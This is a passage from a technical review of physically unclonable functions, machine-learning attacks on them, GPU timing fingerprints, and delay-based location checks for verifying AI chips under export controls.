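The usual measure of difference is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings of bits differ. The strings 10110 and 10010 have a distance of one. Dividing by the length gives the fractional Hamming distance, which here is 0.2. For a good marker, the fractional distance is small between repeated readings of one object and near one half between readings of different objects. In simulations of *InterPUF* (2026), a marker for the base layer that connects several chips in one package, the average was 0.019 for repeated readings and 0.465 for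 different objects.

A false rejection happens when the verifier rejects the right object, and a false acceptance when it accepts the wrong one. Suppose a response has 256 bits, and each bit has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. This is close to the 4.57 per cent that Rührmair and colleagues cite for an arbiter PUF after a temperature change of 45 °C. A genuine marker will then differ from its record in about 13 bits on average. An unrelated marker has a 50 per cent chance of matching each bit, so it will differ in about 128.

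Let the verifier accept up to 64 differing bits. If all the bits are independent, the probability that an unrelated marker passes is the chance of at most 64 heads in 256 tosses:

P = [C(256,0) + C(256,1) + … + C(256,64)] / 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁶

Here C(256,k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of 256. A similar sum gives a false rejection probability of about 10⁻²⁷. The rate in practice will be higher, because bad contacts and ageing chips will cause rejections far more often than chance will.

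The calculation depends heavily on the bits being independent. Neighbouring circuits on a chip often vary together, and every chip of one design may tend towards the same value in certain positions. A 256-bit response might therefore vary only as much as 64 independent bits. With 64 independent bits and a threshold of 16, still a quarter of the length, an unrelated marker passes with a probability of about 4 in 100,000, more than a hundred billion times the probability for 256 independent bits.

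An issuer can check for this by measuring the fractional distances between many pairs of different chips. If the distances have mean p and standard deviation s, the response behaves like p(1 − p)/s² independent bits. With a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.031 corresponds to about 256 independent bits, and one of 0.0625 to only 64. The false acceptance rate depends on this standard deviation, so a vendor who quotes only the length of a response has not given enough information to estimate it.

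Temperature is the main source of noise in silicon. Gassend and colleagues suggest that for changes of around 100 °C, the verifier should treat one PUF as two or three separate ones and use the record that fits the current temperature. For a GPU, this could mean enrolling the marker once while the chip is idle and once while it is under load.

An additional problem with optical markers is that a small shift or rotation changes many bits at once. In *Fast and robust speckle pattern authentication by scale invariant feature transform algorithm*, Lio, Bruno and colleagues (2025) instead use software that finds distinctive points in each speckle image and counts how many match, so the threshold becomes a number of matching points. The software recognised patterns from three light-scattering materials even after they rotated, enlarged or cropped the images. However, they recorded the images at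 a steady 23 °C on a vibration-isolating table, where conditions are much more stable than in a data centre aisle.

### Checking one identity or searching for an unknown one

In the basic protocol, the verifier uses the serial number to find the right record, so each check requires only one comparison. A false-acceptance rate of 4 in 100,000 may be tolerable in this case. If 10,000 wrong chips were each checked against the record of a particular genuine chip, on average fewer than one would pass by chance.

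Suppose customs officers seize a GPU whose number someone has ground off. To identify it, they must compare its reading with every record. In a registry of a million chips, the marker with 64 independent bits gives about 39 false matches, possibly alongside the right chip. With 256 independent bits, the expected number of false matches is about 2 in 10 billion. The search also works only if the issuer gave all the chips at least one challenge in common. Otherwise, the officers would have to apply each record's challenges in turn.

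An inspector who doesn't trust the serial numbers may want to use marker readings to check whether an operator has shown the same chips at two sites. Comparing each of 5,000 readings from one site with each of 5,000 from the other takes 25 million comparisons. At a false-match rate of 4 in 100,000, the inspector would find about 1,000 apparent duplicates even if the operator were honest.

A stricter threshold reduces false matches but rejects more genuine markers. If the verifier allows at most 10 of 64 bits to differ, instead of 16, an unrelated marker passes about once in 100 million comparisons, and a search through a million records will usually give no false match. But at 5 per cent noise, about 3 in 10,000 genuine markers will fail, compared with about 1 in 100 million at the 16-bit threshold. A serial number is therefore useful even though anyone can copy it, because it lets the verifier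 use a looser threshold.

### Turning a noisy reading into a key

A threshold doesn't work when the reading is used as a cryptographic key, because a key with one wrong bit is a different key. The chip must first correct its reading using helper data, which it computes at enrolment and can store in ordinary, unprotected memory.

Suppose five memory cells read 10110 at enrolment. The chip picks a random secret bit, say 1, and repeats it five times to get 11111. It then combines the two strings with exclusive-or (XOR), which gives a one wherever they differ. The result, 01001, is the helper data. At a later start-up, one cell flips and the cells read 10010. The chip XORs this reading with the helper data and gets 11011. Most of these bits are ones, so the chip decodes the secret bit as 1.

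The chip does this for every bit of the key, then usually passes the result through a hash function, a one-way calculation that mixes the bits thoroughly. With 5 per cent noise and five cells per bit, the chip would get at least one bit of a 128-bit key wrong in about 14 per cent of starts. Using eleven cells per bit, or 1,408 in all, would reduce this to about 7 in 10,000. Real products use more efficient codes than repetition. A steadier marker also needs fewer cells: at 0.12 per cent, the highest error rate in the oxide-breakdown tests, three cells per bit would do about as well as eleven do at 5 per cent.

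Ganji and Tajik (2020), in *Physically Unclonable Functions and AI*, warn that helper data always leaks something about the response. In the example, anyone who reads 01001 knows that the cells originally held either 01001 or its opposite, 10110. If both are equally likely, the secret bit is still safe. But if this type of cell starts up as a one 70 per cent of the time, 10110 is more likely because it has more ones, and an attacker can guess the secret bit correctly 70 per cent of the time. A design with biased cells therefore needs either further processing or many more cells. For this reason, Spenke and colleagues avoid helper data and prefer to compare raw responses with a threshold.

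Ganji and Tajik also cite attacks that recovered a chip's responses by measuring the power it drew while correcting errors. Such attacks require laboratory work on each chip.

A chip with a derived key can sign its answers, as a device in a foil enclosure does. The registry can then publish the keys needed to check those signatures instead of keeping a list of responses secret.

### Why delay circuits can be learned

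A strong PUF has no such protection around its responses, so it is secure only as long as they stay unpredictable. The arbiter PUF doesn't meet this condition. Each stage gives one of the two racing signals a small lead, and the challenge decides only which signal gets it. The response is the sign of a sum:

r = sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₄x₆₄)

Manufacturing sets wᵢ, the difference in delay at stage i. The value xᵢ is +1 or −1, depending on whether the signals cross an even or odd number of times from that stage to the end. Anyone who knows the design can work out xᵢ from the challenge. The circuit's 2⁶⁴ responses therefore depend on only 64 secret numbers, or slightly more if the model includes the delay at the end of the race.

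Every observed pair narrows down what these numbers can be. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (Fei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a three-stage circuit, where an attacker who has seen three particular pairs has a 72 per cent chance of guessing the next response correctly, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. A learning program narrows the numbers down in the same way, using thousands of pairs from a 64-stage circuit. Spenke and colleagues estimate that even ten 128-stage arbiter PUFs together contain only about 1.3 kilobytes of information, roughly as much as a page of text.

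Gassend and colleagues had considered this kind of attack the most plausible, but thought that accurate timing models would be very hard to build. They estimated that a forger would need to know the delays to within 0.01 per cent, but this assumed a model of every wire and transistor. Learning programs need much less, because they only have to predict which signal arrives first.

The forger doesn't have to get every bit right either, so a threshold that looks very safe against unrelated markers may be much too loose against software trained to imitate the genuine one. With a threshold of 64 wrong bits out of 256, an imitation that predicts 75 per cent of the bits correctly passes about half the time, and one that predicts 80 per cent passes almost always. If the verifier lowers the threshold to 30, the forger needs to predict about 88 per cent to pass half the time. At 5 per cent noise, the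 stricter threshold would still reject only about 6 genuine readings in a million.

### Published results on prediction

*Machine learning attacks on 65nm Arbiter PUFs* reports a model that reached 90 per cent accuracy after training on only 500 pairs from real chips with 64 stages. Rührmair and colleagues did the most thorough early study. In their simulations of a 64-stage circuit, 640 pairs gave 95 per cent accuracy and 18,050 gave 99.9 per cent. The number of pairs needed was roughly 0.5(k + 1)/ε, where k is the number of stages and ε is the error rate, so doubling the number of stages only roughly doubles the number of pairs an attacker needs. They then collected 200,000 pairs from each of 20 real circuits, ten on custom chips and ten on field-programmable gate arrays, and found that the results closely matched the simulations.

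They count an attack as successful if the model predicts the PUF's responses more accurately than the PUF itself reproduces them across the temperatures, voltages and ageing expected in use. A verifier then can't tell the model from the PUF by counting errors.

Designers responded with more complicated circuits. An XOR arbiter PUF sends the same challenge to several arbiter PUFs and outputs a one if an odd number of them output a one. In a feed-forward PUF, an early comparison inside the circuit sets a later switch, so the challenge no longer controls the whole path. Fei and colleagues compare how many challenge-response pairs two earlier studies needed to predict such circuits with more than 90 per cent accuracy. One of these studies, *Neural Network Modeling Attacks on Arbiter-PUF-Based Designs* (Wisiol, Thapaliya and colleagues, 2022), generally needed about a tenth as many pairs as earlier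 attacks. The last column of the table below converts the number of pairs into the number of checks with 256-bit responses.

| Circuit | One-bit pairs for over 90% accuracy | Equivalent number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| Arbiter PUF, 64 stages | 2,000 | 8 |
| XOR of 2 | 8,000–10,000 | 31–39 |
| XOR of 4 | 30,000–80,000 | 120–310 |
| XOR of 6 | 800,000–2 million | 3,100–7,800 |
| XOR of 7 | 2.4–20 million | 9,400–78,000 |
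| Feed-forward, 1 loop | 20,000–40,000 | 80–160 |
| Feed-forward, 2 loops | 90,000–120,000 | 350–470 |

An eavesdropper could thus copy a plain arbiter PUF after about eight inspections. Copying an XOR of seven might take an eavesdropper longer than a GPU's working life, but the chip's holder doesn't have to wait for inspections. At 10 microseconds per response, the holder could collect 20 million pairs from its own chip in just over three minutes.

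More XORs make learning harder. *A New Security Boundary of Component Differentially Challenged XOR PUFs* (2022) tested an older method, logistic regression, which needed 2.5 million pairs for six XORs, 10 million for seven and 40 million for eight. With nine, it found no solution in 48 hours, even with 100 million pairs. However, each added circuit adds noise, because a single flipped bit changes the combined output. If every arbiter PUF has an error rate of 5 per cent, an XOR of seven is wrong about 26 per cent of the time, and a verifier who accepts up to 64 wrong bits in 256 would reject a genuine chip more often than not.

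A 2015 attack exploited the noise itself, using how often each response flipped to learn the component circuits one at a time. Yu and Devadas say that this made even circuits with more than 20 XORs fairly easy to learn from a few hundred thousand response bits. According to Ganji and Tajik, the attack also worked on an XOR arbiter PUF in a real radio-frequency tag.

### The designs and attacks of 2025 and 2026

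One answer to the 2015 attack was to make the circuits so reliable that attackers could learn nothing from their noise. Sayadi, Nguyen and colleagues showed in *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack* (2025) that an attacker who can choose the challenges can still learn the component circuits, even if those circuits never make an error. In simulations, the group learned each circuit in an XOR of 16 with about 94 per cent accuracy. On a real field-programmable gate array, it reached just over 96 per cent for each circuit in an XOR of nine. Collecting the responses took about 57 hours, and each run of the learning program took two or three minutes.

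These figures are for the component circuits, and errors compound when the outputs are combined. If the errors are independent, nine models with 96.2 per cent accuracy predict the combined response about 75 per cent of the time, and sixteen models with 94 per cent accuracy do so less than 60 per cent of the time. If the verifier allows 64 errors in 256 responses, the nine models would pass nearly half the time and the sixteen would almost always fail. The group's combined method is more worrying because it also trains on the final responses. It predicted the output of a simulated, perfectly reliable XOR of ten circuits with 93 per cent accuracy.

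Two designs from 2026 are supposed to resist learning, but the tests were weak. Acharya, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Development of an ML/DL Attack Resistance of RC-Based PUF*, built a reconfigurable circuit from resistors and capacitors, with 32-bit challenges and responses. They collected 80,000 pairs for each configuration and trained five kinds of model, which predicted new response bits with only 50 to 53 per cent accuracy. They conclude that nobody can learn the circuit with such methods. Yet 55 per cent of its response bits are ones, so always guessing "one" would have been more accurate than any of the five models. Acharya and colleagues had also deliberately trained the models until they fitted the training data perfectly, which tends to make a model memorise noise, so the low accuracy is better evidence of poor models than of a circuit that resists learning.

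The test in *InterPUF* used one simple method, logistic regression, with 8,000 simulated training pairs. The model was about 52 per cent accurate on new pairs and only 46 per cent accurate on the training pairs, so it had learned nothing. According to Fei and colleagues' comparison, attackers need at least 30,000 pairs for an XOR of four, so a failure at 8,000 is weak evidence of security.

Attacks on these circuits also tend to succeed suddenly. Fei and colleagues note that the accuracy of an attacker's model usually stays between 50 and 60 per cent until it has enough challenge-response pairs, then jumps above 90 per cent. A test that stops too early can therefore make a weak design look perfect. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) recommends that researchers report accuracy together with the number of exposed pairs at which an attack first succeeds.

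Fei and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't depend on any learning program. They simulate more than a million circuits of one design, group those that give the same responses to the observed challenges, and measure how far each group agrees on new ones. Agreement means that the observed challenge-response pairs help predict the new responses. In every design they tested, a single pair was enough to change the probabilities of new responses. This was true even of the configurable tristate PUF, which switches between several internal circuits and which no published attack has broken.

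They conclude that this design is insecure too, but predicting single bits slightly better than chance is far from enough to forge a full response. An attacker who predicts 55 per cent of the bits would still get about 115 out of 256 wrong. The record of earlier designs supports their conclusion, though. Researchers proposed the interpose PUF in 2018 and others broke it in 2020, and a feed-forward design from 2020 was broken in 2024.

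### Defences and what they cost

The most direct defence is to limit how many responses anyone can collect. Yu and Devadas describe a "lockdown" protocol in which the chip releases new responses only after the server has proved its identity. The server can then ration them, and reduce the ration if attacks improve. The chip also contributes part of each challenge, so an attacker can't repeat the same one to measure noise. In theory, learning certain XOR circuits requires a number of responses that grows exponentially with the circuits' size, but Yu and Devadas concede that the safe number in practice still depends on the best known attacks. This defence also gives the registry more power, because an inspector from another country can't read the marker unless the registry's server cooperates.

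A chip can instead hide its raw responses. Gassend and colleagues call a PUF "controlled" if it can be reached only through an algorithm physically bound to it. The algorithm passes each response through a one-way hash function and releases only the result, so a learning program has no raw responses to fit. The chip has to correct all errors in a response before hashing it, because changing one input bit changes the hash completely. Rührmair and colleagues consider this effective against attackers who stay outside the chip, as long as the hash function is secure. An attacker who probes the wires between the PUF and the hash circuit can still collect raw responses. Gassend and colleagues suggested running the PUF's own delay wires over the control circuit, so that inserting a probe would damage the PUF.

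Hashing the challenge before it reaches the PUF takes less circuitry and stops attackers from choosing useful challenges. Sayadi and colleagues point out that it doesn't prevent the attack from 2015, which only needs to repeat the same challenge. They give the size of a small hash circuit as 865 logic gates, while a basic radio tag has between 200 and 2,000 gates for all its security functions. On a GPU with billions of transistors, the extra gates would hardly matter.

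Spenke and colleagues create the marker only when someone checks it. For each check on their field-programmable gate array, the verifier sends a 556-kilobyte design that places a 64-stage arbiter PUF at random positions among 1,428 logic elements. The chip takes up to 28 seconds to reconfigure itself and then answers the usual challenges. The chip's holder can't study the circuit beforehand because they don't know the layout. The issuer has to enrol many layouts and keep them all secret, which Spenke and colleagues call a significant effort. A GPU's wiring is fixed, so the method could identify only a programmable chip next to the GPU.

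Nonlinearity alone has not been a reliable defence, although circuits with more complicated physics might also be harder to learn. Ganji and Tajik's survey reports that genetic algorithms broke a PUF made of nonlinear current mirrors, and decision trees broke one based on nonlinear voltage curves. Ganji and Tajik trust proofs of how many examples any learner would need more than lists of programs that failed to learn a PUF.

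For an AI chip, hiding the marker's responses or deriving a key from them is better than sending them in the open, because the holder can query the marker for months and a few thousand extra gates add almost nothing to the chip's cost. But the verifier then sees only the output of a calculation, and can't tell from outside whether the chip derives its key from random structure or stores an ordinary key that the manufacturer may have copied. A verifier who accepts such a chip has to trust the manufacturer's account of the design or take some chips apart to check it.

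## Identifying an AI chip by its own timing

Nobody can peel off a marker that is part of the die, but most such markers need a new chip design or firmware that lets a program read them. Identifying a chip by its timing needs neither, because any program that runs on a GPU can measure how long the chip's parts take to do a job. These times differ slightly between chips of the same model.

A large GPU contains more than a hundred processor units, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. They share memory through a network of wires on the die. In *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) give two likely reasons why timing differs between chips. First, transistors and wires vary slightly, as in an arbiter PUF. Second, the factory leaves different units switched off on different chips. The L40, a data-centre GPU, uses 142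 of the 144 units in its design.

In *DRAWNAPART*, Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2022) first used such differences to tell identical GPUs apart, to warn that websites could track visitors this way. A script in the browser timed drawing jobs aimed at different processor units. Among ten computers with the same Nvidia graphics card, it picked the right one 95.8 per cent of the time. The group also tried a faster method. The units raced for a lock that only one could hold at a time, and the order in which they got it served as the fingerprint. In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting*, Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz (2025) had the units race to increase a shared counter instead.

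### The race for a shared counter

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) turns the counter race into a challenge and response for data-centre GPUs, to try to identify each chip by its timing. Existing location checks use a key stored inside the chip, which an owner might extract with a focused ion beam or a laser microscope.

The challenge is a number called a seed. The program feeds it to a pseudorandom number generator, which produces a long series that looks random but is always the same for a given seed. In each round, the program uses the series to pick one thread (a single strand of the program) in every processor unit and set a short delay for it. After the delay, the thread reads the shared counter and adds one. The hardware lets only one thread do this at a time, so the number a thread reads shows its place in the order of arrival. After many rounds,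 the program joins these numbers into one list, which is the response.

Every chip that receives the same seed uses the same threads and delays, but the order of arrival differs because a given unit reaches the counter slightly sooner on one chip than on another. At intervals, the program also makes all the units wait for each other, so that they race to the counter again. Nvidia doesn't disclose the inner workings of its chips, so Tee and Happel found these settings by trial and error, and it isn't clear exactly which physical differences determine the order.

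The distance between two responses is the sum of the absolute differences at each position. If three threads read 0, 1 and 2 in one run and 0, 2 and 1 in another, the distance is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.

The test used 24 Nvidia H200s rented through the cloud marketplace Vast.ai. Each chip ran two seeds ten times each, making 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds. For each seed, eight runs served as enrolment and two as later checks. The program matched each check to the closest enrolled response. With a single reading, it identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 97.3 to 99.5). Errors occurred when a chip gave a reading far from its usual one. When the program took two readings and used the better match, it was right every time (interval 98.5 to 100 per cent).

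In a separate test with 8 chips and 16 seeds, a new seed gave a clearly different response, so a holder can't record one answer and reuse it for later challenges with new seeds. But the issuer has to enrol every seed it may want to use. Enrolling one seed takes eight runs of 2.9 seconds, or about 23 seconds. Enrolling enough seeds to use a new one every week for five years would take about 100 minutes on each chip before sale, or 1.7 million hours of GPU time for a million chips.

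### From 24 chips to a million

A run of 240 correct checks would give the lower limit of 98.5 per cent. If the true accuracy were that low, the chance of such a run would still be 0.985²⁴⁰, or about 2.7 per cent. A verifier with 98.5 per cent accuracy who checked a million chips would misidentify about 15,000 of them, and each would look like a swapped chip.

Even this limit is optimistic, because all the checks came from the same 24 chips. Ten runs on one chip mostly measure how consistent that chip is and provide little information about how much it differs from unmeasured chips. If each chip counts as a single test, 24 successes are compatible with an accuracy as low as 86 per cent.

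The task also gets harder as the fleet grows. The program could confuse a reading with only 23 wrong chips in the test, compared with 999,999 in the fleet. If 1 per cent of all pairs were too alike to separate, a sample of 24 chips, which form 276 pairs, would still contain no such pair about 6 per cent of the time. Each chip in the fleet would then have about 10,000 look-alikes. An inspector who starts from the serial number doesn't have to search the whole fleet, but a holder with 100 other chips could expect one of them to pass both as itself and as a missing chip.

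A larger test would settle much of this. Many AI data centres hold more than 2,500 chips, which is enough to compare about three million pairs. If no pair matched, the share of look-alike pairs would probably be below one in a million.

A program that always picks the closest match will name an enrolled chip even when the reading comes from one that nobody enrolled, such as a decoy. To reject such a chip, the verifier needs a distance threshold and a false-acceptance rate. Tee and Happel show that distances between chips are mostly larger than distances between runs on the same chip, but they don't report a false-acceptance rate.

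They also have not tested whether a chip gives the same response after shipping, a power cycle or a large change in temperature. In earlier work, Laor and colleagues could tell ten Intel computers apart with up to 93 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50.3 per cent after a reboot. Some machines kept their fingerprint, while others changed it at each restart. That method ran in a web browser, which adds noise, so the counter race may do better.

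### A map of delays to memory

A second method measures how long each of a GPU's processor units takes to fetch data from the cache, a fast memory on the die. On an L40, Alpay and Başaran found times between 222 and 339 clock cycles, depending on the unit and where in the cache the data lay, contrary to the usual assumption that the cache is equally fast for every unit. Repeated measurements differed by less than a hundredth of a cycle.

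*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) presents an identity check based on such measurements. Customers who rent a GPU and suspect the provider of supplying a different one can run the check without special access to the machine. The program places one task on each processor unit and runs the tasks one at a time so that they don't disturb each other. Each task reads from memory many times, starting each read only after the previous one finishes. This produces a table of times with a row for each unit and a column for each memory region.

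The program summarizes the raw times as averages, spreads and extremes. It then hashes the summary, the raw data, and its own source code and settings. Together the hashes form a certificate, which a verifier can check without owning a GPU.

The hashes can show whether the numbers were changed after hashing, but not whether they came from a chip. This matters little to customers who run the program themselves, but in an export inspection the holder would run it and could submit a map recorded months earlier. The map has no seed, so an honest new reading looks almost the same as an old one. The map is also easy to imitate. On the L40, a formula with one number for each unit and one for each memory location accounted for 87 per cent of the variation, and adding a second number for each raised this to 98 per cent. A decoy would therefore need to store only a few hundred numbers and add a little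 noise.

The map is very stable, at least for a few hours. Alpay and Alpay kept an RTX 5090, a consumer card, almost fully loaded for six hours and mapped it 358 times, about once a minute. Every map had a correlation of at least 0.9997 with the first. The typical unit's time varied by 0.09 cycles, or 0.025 per cent of the average. They didn't switch the card off between maps.

Alpay and Alpay also report that a program told two chips apart with 100 per cent accuracy, but the chips were different products, an RTX 5090 with 170 active processor units and an RTX PRO 6000 with 188. Counting the units would have been enough to distinguish them. Alpay and Alpay removed differences in average speed and spread before the comparison, so the maps also differ in shape, but this is to be expected of two designs. They acknowledge this, and rely on earlier work by others for chips of the same model.

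Alpay and Başaran provide better evidence, from two L40s. The chips' average times were almost equal, at 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but their maps had a correlation of only 0.63, and a program assigned every reading to the right chip. How well this would work for thousands of L40s depends on why the maps differ, and a test of two chips can't establish that. The factory can switch off two of 144 units in at most 10,296 ways, so about 97 chips in a million would share each pattern. If the pattern caused most of the difference between maps, only variation in the silicon could separate those chips.

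Identification also depends on the chip's workload. Alpay and Başaran trained a program to recognise individual processor units from readings of an idle L40. When the chip was busy, the program was right only 8.5 per cent of the time, even though the units' average times had not changed. Training it on readings from a busy chip restored its accuracy to 91.4 per cent.

To detect that a provider has swapped one L40 for another, the customer needs a timing map of the original chip from an earlier day. A chip that was the wrong one from the start would still pass.

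### Recognising the model

A verifier can establish a chip's model more easily than its identity, because it needs only one reference for the whole model. To check the model, Alpay and Alpay spread 64 addresses across most of a GPU's main memory and had every processor unit read each address without using the cache. They then divided the units into the two groups whose times differed most.

The division found no real groups on a V100, an older data-centre chip. On an H200 it found two groups of 66 units, and each group took about 31 cycles longer to reach the other group's half of the memory than its own. The B200 consists of two dies in one package, and its groups had 74 units each. A read took 278 cycles on a unit's own die and 308 on the other die.

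This could expose an older GPU in a newer model's housing, even without a record of the individual chip. But Alpay and Alpay tested only one chip from each of three models, all of different generations, so closely related models may be hard to tell apart. The verifier also has to control the program, because otherwise a holder who knows the expected pattern can report it without measuring the chip.

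*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses rounding errors for the same purpose. GPUs of different designs round decimal numbers slightly differently, and over a long calculation the errors add up to a pattern shared by all chips of the same design. The pattern can show that a holder did the work on the declared type of GPU, but not which individual chip they used.

### Distance from signal delay

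Neither the identity of a chip nor its model shows where it is. For that, a verifier can time its answer. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. They have to go there and back, so each millisecond of round trip allows a distance of at most about 100 kilometres:

d ≤ 200 × (t − p) / 2

Here d is the distance in kilometres, t is the measured round-trip time in milliseconds, and p is the time the chip needs to compute its answer. If a server in Singapore receives a reply after 8 milliseconds and the chip needs 1 millisecond to answer, the chip is at most 700 kilometres from the server. The verifier can use several servers in known places, called landmarks. Each measurement places the chip within a circle around that landmark, so the chip must be where the circles overlap.

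The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) report *Location Verification for AI Chips* points out that radio and satellite signals travel at about 300,000 kilometres per second, faster than signals in fibre. No chip holder can exceed that speed, so it is the safe assumption, and it raises the distance limit to 150 kilometres per millisecond of round-trip time. But IAPS expects that chips in their declared locations would then often fail the check, perhaps more than half the time, because internet traffic takes detours and is delayed in queues.

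A chip that replies promptly must be near, but a late reply reveals very little about its location, because the holder can always delay a reply and network delays don't always match distance. IAPS found that a round trip from Seoul to Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one from Seoul to Bratislava, which is nine times as far. A verifier should therefore set a fixed time limit and treat the location of any chip that misses it as unknown.

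Alpay and Alpay show that accuracy depends heavily on having landmarks nearby. In their first attempt, with 30 landmarks and a host in Sofia, the tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres, and Reykjavik passed as a possible location. They then located the host of a B200 using RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices. Of the 169 devices that responded, they discarded one because its reading was physically impossible for its registered location. Measurements from the others placed the host within 44 kilometres of the declared data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations tested. The nearest device measured a delay of 0.79 milliseconds, which gives a circle with a radius of 79 kilometres. For a V100 with no landmark so close, the result was 270 kilometres.

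These measurements timed the connection to an open port on the host computer and did not involve the GPU. The certificate stores the location data with the GPU's map, but nothing in it shows that the computer that answered contained the GPU.

A location check has to time a response from the chip itself. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a rudimentary version has worked on Nvidia's H100, using the chip's built-in key to prove its identity. It estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The check works only once a chip is installed and online, so it can't detect diversion during shipping or storage.

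### The cost of a slow answer

If the timing fingerprint replaces the key, the time p in the formula becomes very large. Tee and Happel's program runs for 2.9 seconds, which the verifier has to subtract from the measured time before working out the distance. A holder who makes the program 1 per cent faster gains 29 milliseconds, enough to hide about 2,900 kilometres at 100 kilometres per millisecond. The holder could move the chip from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, and still answer a server in Malaysia on time if the fibre line is reasonably direct.

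An extra 1 per cent of speed is a small gain for a chip. Tee and Happel mention two ways to run faster, overclocking (running the chip at a higher clock rate than its maker intended) and rewriting the program. To keep the slack below 100 kilometres, the verifier would have to know the fastest possible running time to within 1 millisecond in 2,900, or 0.03 per cent. The running times of honest chips would have to be just as regular, since the verifier must allow extra time for any variation.

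| Answer | Time needed | Gain from a 1% speed-up | Slack in fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter race of Tee and Happel | 2.9 s | 29 ms | 2,900 km |
| Race for a lock, prototype of Laor and colleagues | 150 ms | 1.5 ms | 150 km |
| Encrypted reply with a stored key | about 10 µs | 0.1 µs | 10 m |

A landmark in the same building doesn't reduce this slack, which comes from the chip and not the network. Petrie and colleagues note that a very close landmark can give a precise location, but they assume the device proves its identity with a well-protected key, a step that takes almost no time.

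Distance bounding is the standard cryptographic method for separating slow work from fast timing. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) describes a version in which both sides first use a shared key to compute a list of secret bits. The verifier then sends quick challenges, and the device answers each with a bit from the list. The time limit for each answer is 2d/c + p, where d is the largest permitted distance, c is the speed of light, and p is now only the time to look up a bit.

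The quick challenges don't work if the holder can read the fingerprint. The genuine chip could run the race in Shenzhen, and the holder could send the finished list to a decoy in Malaysia a few milliseconds later. The decoy would then answer every challenge on time. The list has to stay inside the chip, where the holder can't copy it, and no ordinary program can guarantee that.

### Relays

A fingerprint stops a stand-in near the verifier from producing the answer itself, because the stand-in can't reproduce the genuine chip's map. Alpay and Alpay argue that this prevents relays, but the stand-in can still forward the question to the genuine chip and return its answer. Only the extra delay can expose that relay. A fingerprint therefore forces the holder to keep the genuine chip running and connected, but it keeps the chip close only if the time limit for answering is tight.

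The stand-in might also compute the answer without the chip. Machine learning has defeated many delay circuits, and Tee and Happel haven't yet tried to simulate their race or speed it up. They suggest developing many fingerprinting programs, so that a holder who has defeated the known ones could still be caught by another. But the issuer would have to enrol every chip with the reserve programs before sale, and keep the programs and results secret for years.

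How much relay a given variation in timing can hide is the subject of Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*. They propose putting a 5G radio in the same package as the GPU, so that the challenge never passes through the holder's computer or network. The verifier sets its time limit T so that 99.9 per cent of honest replies meet it. If the fastest honest reply takes T₀, a holder can hide a relay of about

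d = 200 × (T − T₀) / 2

kilometres, with both times in milliseconds. In simulations of an ordinary 5G cell, the gap between T and T₀ was 39.28 milliseconds, enough to hide more than 3,900 kilometres. Most of the gap came from chips waiting for their turn to transmit. With a low-latency kind of 5G the gap shrank to 2.60 milliseconds, or 260 kilometres, and the verifier rejected every reply that came through a relay of 300 kilometres or more.

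Under this rule, an honest chip replies late about once in a thousand checks. In the simulations, shutting a chip down permanently after one failure disabled 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks. Rajaraman and colleagues instead let the chip compute for a short time after each successful check, and flag it if it fails 9 of its last 1,000 checks. This method flagged every simulated relay of 100 kilometres or more, and no honest chip. Repeated checks can thus detect a relay too short for a single check to catch reliably.

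The design needs new, tamper-resistant chip packages and a private 5G cell at each site, and the simulations had only one chip per cell. The verifier would also have to trust the telephone company that runs the cell, because its records show which cell the chip is using. Rajaraman and colleagues regard fingerprints like Tee and Happel's as complementary, because their system locates a chip only after something else has identified it. The counter race takes 2.9 seconds per answer, which is too slow for the timed reply, but it could confirm a chip's identity occasionally while the frequent location checks rely on a key in the package.

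A verifier can also avoid relays by asking for the chip itself. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the US Commerce Department pick serial numbers at random and require the holders to ship those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Staff would have to check for replicas and swapped serial numbers. A timing check on a test machine could help if the chip's fingerprint survives removal and transport.

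### What the registry still has to do

The counter race still depends on a registry's first job, supplying the expected response. The issuer has to store responses for every chip and every seed, and keep them secret until use. The memory map needs less storage, but the verifier still has to hold an earlier map of the same chip. Only the check of a chip's model works without records of individual chips.

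Timing gives some evidence of a chip's origin, because an old chip can't easily pass for a new design when the verifier controls the test. Showing that a particular chip came from Nvidia's factory still requires the issuer's record.

The slowness of the counter race helps prevent double counting. A chip needs 2.9 seconds for each answer, so if two inspectors challenge two sites at the same moment, one chip should not be able to answer both on time. The inspectors would have to agree on the moment, but they wouldn't have to share their lists of chips. If they check on different days, they still need to compare records.

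Location checks do a small part of the fourth job, recording a chip's present status. They show where a chip is now, even if its database entry is out of date, but not whether it is stolen or has lost its export licence. IAPS wants to combine them with a central registry of where each chip is supposed to be, as do Avellar and Grunewald, because a holder can fake a location much more easily when the verifier doesn't know where the chip should be. The verifier also has to trust whoever runs the landmarks. IAPS cites a study in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift the apparent location by about 700 kilometres.

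## Checking a marker against a signed description

The timing methods still need a registry to supply the expected response. An issuer can instead measure the marker once at the factory, sign the measurement, and store the signed record on the object. An inspector then needs only a reader and the issuer's public key, and can work offline.

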